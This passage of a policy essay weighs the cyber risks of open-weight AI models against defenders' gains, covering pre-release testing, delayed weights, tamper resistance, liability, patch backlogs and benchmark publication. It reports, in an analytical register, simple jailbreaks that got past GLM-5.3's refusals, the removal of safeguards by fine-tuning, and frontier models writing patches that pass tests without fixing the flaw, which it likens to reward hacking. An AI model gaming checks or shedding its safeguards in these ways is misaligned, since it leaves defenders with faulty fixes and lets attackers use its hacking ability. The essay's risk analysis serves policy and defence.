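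The answer also depends on what a developer counts as already available. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models on biology, but on hacking they compared it only with o3, a hosted model. Their study therefore doesn't measure how much gpt-oss added to the hacking ability that people could already download. It is somewhat reassuring that gpt-oss was weaker than o3, but OpenAI can't ban a user of gpt-oss as it could a user of o3.

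### Testing a modified model before release

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss as an attacker might and then tested it, which is still the clearest example of the kind of testing Wei and colleagues want. Casper and colleagues read the published reports on ten widely downloaded open-weight models from 2025 and found such a test only for gpt-oss, though other developers may have run tests without reporting them.

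A test can give the developer a reason to hold the weights back, though it doesn't slow an attacker by itself. It has to happen before release because the weights can't be withdrawn afterwards. The full test is expensive, but a developer can at least give the model more attempts and a better scaffold.

The harder problem is that attackers have much more time than testers. They can keep altering the weights for years, using methods nobody had thought of when the developer ran its test. Casper and colleagues list several alterations besides fine-tuning, including merging two models and cutting parts out of one, and say that no existing set of tests covers them all. The developer therefore has poor grounds for releasing a model if a modified version scores just under the danger level.

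Governments can help by testing a model while it is still hosted, before its weights are released. UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they reported no attempt to train it further.

### Delaying or withholding the weights

Developers can delay releasing a model's weights, as Z.ai briefly did with GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the time for safety tests with approved security partners, then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

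Delaying the release of a model's weights postpones everything an attacker might do with them, including the training and the repeated attempts, but two weeks adds little. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about 18 weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so if the two models are roughly comparable, the delay extended the defenders' head start from about 18 weeks to 20.

The delay doesn't seem to have produced lasting safeguards either. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so outsiders should repeat that comparison. Even if GLM-5.3's refusals had been strong, people who downloaded the model could soon have removed them by retraining it.

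Withholding a model's weights entirely would keep the model out of attackers' hands, barring theft. The protection lasts until another developer releases something similar, which may not take long, since several Chinese companies have been publishing strong models within weeks of each other. One developer can delay attackers for a while, but a longer delay requires most of its rivals to withhold their weights too.

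Casper and colleagues describe some arrangements between fully open and fully closed models. A developer could publish part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, so that users still need the developer's permission to run it. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. A developer could also publish encrypted weights that work only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but leading models have hundreds of billions.

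### Filtering the training data

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous information by removing certain texts from its training data. There is decent evidence that this works in biology. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the models, but it also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI had less success when it roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

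It's unclear whether filtering the base model's training data could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge. Filtering that data also wouldn't stop the model from learning skills in later practice, which Z.ai says produced GLM-5.3's gains. A developer could leave security tasks out of that practice, but ordinary programming tasks might teach much of the same skill.

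An automatic check makes the problem worse, because an attacker can use it to find rare successes and train the model on them. Suppose filtering reduced an agent's success rate on some task from one in ten to one in a thousand. If each attempt cost $0.28, as DeepSeek's did on AISI's easier tasks, one success would cost the attacker about $280 on average. Filtering would be a serious obstacle only if it left the model with practically no successes.

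The agent can also look up information that was filtered out of its training data. Casper and colleagues describe a model that learned nothing about biological threats in training but could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Nobody seems to have tested how well a filtered model does on long tasks when it can search for the missing information.

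### Making the weights resist alteration

Some researchers try to train models so that later fine-tuning can't easily restore a dangerous skill or remove a safeguard. They measure resistance in training steps, which are single adjustments of the model's parameters. Developers of these defences often report that the defences survive thousands of steps. When other researchers attack them, the best fail after several hundred steps and many fail within dozens, according to Casper and colleagues.

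Even a defence that survived thousands of steps might not help much, because Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Stronger defences also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The realistic aim is to make altering a model expensive enough to deter some people. Normann and colleagues spent $121 training a small hacking model, so the cost would have to rise well above that.

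Tamper resistance also doesn't stop the cheapest methods of improving an agent, such as running it more often or changing its instructions or workflow, because these don't change the weights. It would be most useful combined with data filtering, where it might stop an attacker from retraining the model to add a skill, but only if filtering had kept that skill out.

### Limiting computing power

A government could require licences for advanced chips, or for renting them in large numbers. Whether this would affect an attacker depends on how much computing power they need. Wei and colleagues used one chip for eight hours in their published experiment. A limit strict enough to prevent that would also stop most university research and be nearly impossible to enforce.

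Running a leading open-weight model takes more, but not much more. eWeek puts GLM-5.3's base model at 700 billion parameters, although *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion for the released model. At one byte per parameter, a model of the larger size needs 700 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on two rented servers with eight H100 chips each. These would cost about $72 an hour at the price Wei and colleagues paid, and thousands of ordinary businesses rent more than this.

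Limits on computing power could have more effect on developers such as Xiaomi, which spend millions of dollars on training. A government that restricted computing on that scale might delay the next generation of open-weight models and all their harmless uses. The restriction would do little about models already released, because attackers can download the results of that training for free.

### Who answers for a modified model?

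California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have kept a fine-tuned model under the original model's rules unless the fine-tuning used more than a set amount of computing. Such a limit is sensible because a small change relies mostly on the developer's work, while a huge amount of further training arguably makes a new model. A model improved as cheaply as the $36 one would still count as the developer's under almost any limit of this kind.

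Without a special law, victims in the United States would have to rely on tort law, the ordinary civil law on harm. Wei and colleagues improved a hacking agent cheaply and without outside help, which would help a victim argue that the developer should have foreseen such an improvement. The victim would still have to show that the model contributed to the harm, which is harder if the attacker was an expert or could have used another model.

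Liability might encourage developers to test modified versions of their models, but it could also discourage testing. A published test shows that the developer took care, but also that it knew what an attacker could do. If courts treated that knowledge mainly as evidence of fault, lawyers would advise against testing. A law requiring the tests could avoid this problem.

A victim also has to find out which model the attacker used. Researchers have developed watermarks, hidden marks that identify a model, but Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning, merging and other common changes can make current ones undetectable. Other methods compare the weights of two models, but the attacker is unlikely to hand over theirs. The strongest open-weight models for hacking come from Chinese companies, so an American who won a case might struggle to collect damages. The MIT licence disclaims the developer's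 liability, although a hacking victim never agreed to it.

### The case for releasing the weights

Open-weight models have benefits that hosted models can't fully match. Some safety research requires direct access to the weights, and AISI says this includes part of its own work. Casper and colleagues mention DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Without such models, developers would choose what outsiders could examine.

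A defender with private code can also run an open-weight model without sending the code to another company, and pays only for the computing. Nobody else can change or withdraw the defender's copy. Withdrawal was a practical concern in June 2026, when the American government's letter led Anthropic to switch off Mythos and Fable for everyone. Four days later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 and which any defender with enough hardware could download and run.

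The harm so far may also be smaller than people feared. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn that there was little public evidence of much change more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous, and now expects an expensive period of adjustment for the software industry.

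Lambert's best example is an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert points out that a real attacker would also have to get victims to the site, so finding the exploit is only one of several steps. That is a fair reason to expect less damage than the test scores suggest. The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence, because a month is a short time to prepare one, and an attack run on a private copy leaves no records with the model's developer.

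## Do defenders gain as much from the same feedback?

Defenders can use the same agents, checks and repeated attempts as attackers. A working exploit shows an attacker how to get in, and an owner who runs it on a copy of the software learns that the flaw is real. Xiao and colleagues designed their SCONE-bench software so that it can also audit a contract before its developer puts it on a blockchain. At GPT-5's average cost, one audit comes to $1.22.

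Owners have some advantages over attackers. They search only their own software, while GPT-5 had to search about 1,425 contracts for each exploit it found. They also have the source code, whereas in 116 of the 541 incidents that Huang and colleagues collected, the public could see only the compiled program. Because owners have permission to attack their own systems, they can copy a whole company network and attack the copy for weeks without locking any real accounts. They can also start testing a product before it is on sale.

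But an attacker needs only one flaw that the owner missed. Suppose an agent finds a given flaw in a quarter of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and the owner repairs everything the agent finds. If the owner and an attacker each make ten attempts, the owner misses the flaw about 6% of the time, and the attacker then has a 94% chance of finding it. With ten such flaws in the program, the attacker finds at least one that the owner missed about 42% of the time. If the owner makes 20 attempts and the attacker still makes ten, that falls to about 3%. Extra attempts can therefore make the program much safer. But although a working exploit proves that a flaw exists, a failed search proves very little about whether any remain, so the defender never gets a signal that the search is finished.

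### Repairs are harder to check

A patch has to stop the attack and keep normal use working. Huang and colleagues test both by replaying the original theft, which must now fail, and some past legitimate transactions, which must still succeed. GPT-5.5's patches stopped the theft in 47.9% of cases, but they passed both tests in only 23.4%. The researchers could run these tests on just 94 of their 541 cases. In 388 of the others, the contract's design didn't allow changes after deployment, so an attacker could exploit a flaw that the owner couldn't patch.

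A patch can pass such a test and still be bad, because the test covers only one known attack and a sample of normal use. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two frontier models patch six complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the software behaved. Few patches succeeded. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added fragile code that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause. This resembles reward hacking, except that the defender is left with the faulty patch. The six flaws were deliberately difficult, so they don't represent ordinary bugs. Results also vary widely between benchmarks. The best agent repaired 41.5% of the flaws in EVMbench at launch, while OpenAI's coding agent repaired 90% in BountyBench.

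Someone then has to install the patch, and the patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, Google's threat researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI to study patches and announcements than to discover new flaws. When an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, the discovery helped customers who patched quickly but exposed the rest. Attackers were exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had joined in by the seventh day.

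### Far more found than fixed

Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software and publishes a running count of what happens to the findings. A post hosted by the security project Openwall (2026) preserves the figures for May, and the current dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
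| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled.

The security company VulnCheck was more critical of Project Glasswing, the programme under which Anthropic shares its Mythos models with selected organisations. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 15 of those fixes were new since September, while Anthropic's list of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000 in the same period.

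Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traces the gap between 217 and 629 to definitions. The 629 figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while 217 includes only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. The larger number seems the better measure of repair, though it leaves out what Glasswing's partners fix in their own products. Anthropic reported early on that one Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain some of the sharpness of its criticism.

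Both sides agree that people are the bottleneck. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates by November and confirmed 94.2% of them as real. Some projects receive unreviewed reports, which their maintainers have to sort. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six as low severity, with nine still to assess. An automatic check can confirm that an input crashes a program, but a person still has to decide whether the crash matters. A false lead wastes a little of an attacker's computing time, but may take up hours of a volunteer's.

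Commercial software has had a similar flood. Microsoft used to fix about 100 flaws a month. These are its three latest monthly releases, as reported by Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes*, Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, and Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*:

| Release | Flaws fixed | Known to be under attack already |
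|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | at least 974 | 2 |
| October 2026 | more than 1,400 | 1 |
| November 2026 | 1,093 | 1 |

Microsoft credits AI for the volume of fixes. Its customers still have to test and install them, and security experts told Krebs that many were already struggling to do so.

Across all software, the organizations that catalogue security flaws had recorded more than 100,000 new ones by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them with AI's help, according to Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws so far this year, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*.

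### Who is ahead?

The 1.4% of recorded flaws that are exploited doesn't show that defenders are doing well, because the percentage depends on how many harmless flaws people record. If researchers recorded another 100,000 trivial bugs, it would fall to 0.7% even if attacks continued unchanged. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, doesn't calculate this percentage, partly because more organisations can now assign numbers to flaws, which raises the count of recorded flaws but not of exploited ones. The total number of recorded flaws has also doubled, so a steady percentage means about twice as many exploited flaws.

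The count of exploited flaws is also incomplete. It includes only attacks that somebody noticed, and many of the year's flaws are too new to have a record of exploitation. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. The count also depends heavily on definitions. Google counted 141 flaws that both became known and were exploited between January and August, about a tenth of VulnCheck's figure for a slightly longer period. Still, Google's count for those eight months already exceeded its total of 127 for all of 2025.

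VulnCheck emphasises that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 numbered flaws it credits to Anthropic. At the overall rate of 1.4%, about six would have been typical, so the difference could easily be chance. The flaws may also have been useless to attackers, or the owners may have repaired them in time, which was the programme's purpose. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher who said in July that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. That may well have been right in July, but it describes only known attacks.

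The most useful number would be how often attackers and defenders find the same flaw. If they rarely do, most repairs fix flaws that attackers would never have exploited. No public count measures this overlap, including Anthropic's ledger. *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second report of a flaw that Anthropic had already found itself, so the ledger's jump in duplicates from two to more than 1,600 doesn't show that other people were finding the flaws first, as VulnCheck thought. Findings that repeat a publicly known issue are counted as "withdrawn", a category that has only 419 entries and also includes several other kinds of findings.

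### Should researchers publish the checks?

A benchmark such as SCONE-bench contains much of what an attacker needs for practice: vulnerable targets, a way to reset them and an automatic check for success. Xiao and colleagues recognised this but published the benchmark because attackers "already have strong financial incentives to build these tools independently", and they wanted to let defenders test and fix their contracts first.

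That argument is convincing for well-funded thieves, who can build their own practice targets and probably have. It is weaker for everyone else, who may want such tools but lack the skill to build them. Huang and colleagues reviewed all 541 of their cases by hand and corrected 141 inconsistencies in the labels. Their benchmark is also public, so anyone who downloads it can use that work without repeating it. This most helps people who could run the software but couldn't have built it.

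However, both benchmarks draw on DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of past thefts with scripts that reproduce them. Most of the contracts in the benchmarks have already lost their money, so an attacker could practise on them but would find little to steal. Publishing the benchmarks also lets outsiders find mistakes. Xiaomi, Ding and Wu, and OpenZeppelin could criticise the checks and answer keys in CyberGym and EVMbench because they could inspect them.

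Training environments raise the stakes, since their main purpose is to improve a model. Xiaomi released about 7,000 tasks along with *MiMo-V2.6*, and security is among the domains. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, around 1,000 of the tasks involve reproducing known flaws, with an automatic check for each. Xiaomi also released a small model to train on them. On its internal security test, the scores were:

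| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Original small model | 5.7 |
| After imitating Xiaomi's larger models | 31.3 |
| After practice on the released security tasks | 47.0 |

Imitation added 25.6 points, and the practice then added another 15.7. The test used the same kind of task as the training, so the improvement may not carry over to writing exploits. Normann and colleagues' small model did badly on the one type of flaw it hadn't practised. Still, a group that wants a cheap model for reproducing known flaws no longer has to build the tasks, write the checks or find a suitable starting model.

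Publishing a test is easier to justify than publishing a thousand practice tasks, because outsiders need the test to check a developer's scores, and a few dozen tasks are usually enough for that. Researchers who need the larger set could apply for it, as they do for restricted models, though this would again let companies decide who gets to study security. It is too late to restrict Xiaomi's tasks, because people can keep the copies they have downloaded.

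### Fewer useful attempts, smaller rewards

Owners can also make flaws less valuable without finding them first, most directly by installing patches faster. In June, the American cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to set patching deadlines by risk instead of by a general severity score. As Cornelißen explains, an agency must ask whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst case, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether somebody has already broken in. Three days would have been just soon enough for the BeyondTrust flaw.

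Limits on repeated attempts work against agents that rely on many tries. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts, but only 14% within three. An owner can set such a limit on a login page or a live service. The limit doesn't stop an attacker from practicing on a private copy, so it helps most where the attacker can't copy the target well.

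Detection also limits attempts, without a fixed cap. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the defenders notice and stop the attacker after a failed attempt with probability *d*, the attacker's chance of getting in before being stopped is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

With *p* at 5%, an attacker gets in 84% of the time if the defenders catch one failure in a hundred, 34% if they catch one in ten, and 10% if they catch half. These figures hold only if the defenders shut out an attacker they catch and the attacker can't come back under another identity.

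Finally, owners can limit how much money any one exploit can reach. GPT-5's contract search cost $1,738 per exploit, so a contract that never let an attacker take more than that would have been a poor target. Splitting the money among several contracts isn't enough if they share code. In simulation, Opus 4.5 drained every trading pool that listed a particular vulnerable token. Withdrawal limits and delays would work better, because they also give the owner time to react. But the limit has to shrink as attacks get cheaper. If the search cost a thirteenth as much, an exploit worth $134 would cover that cost, and few businesses could operate with a limit that low.
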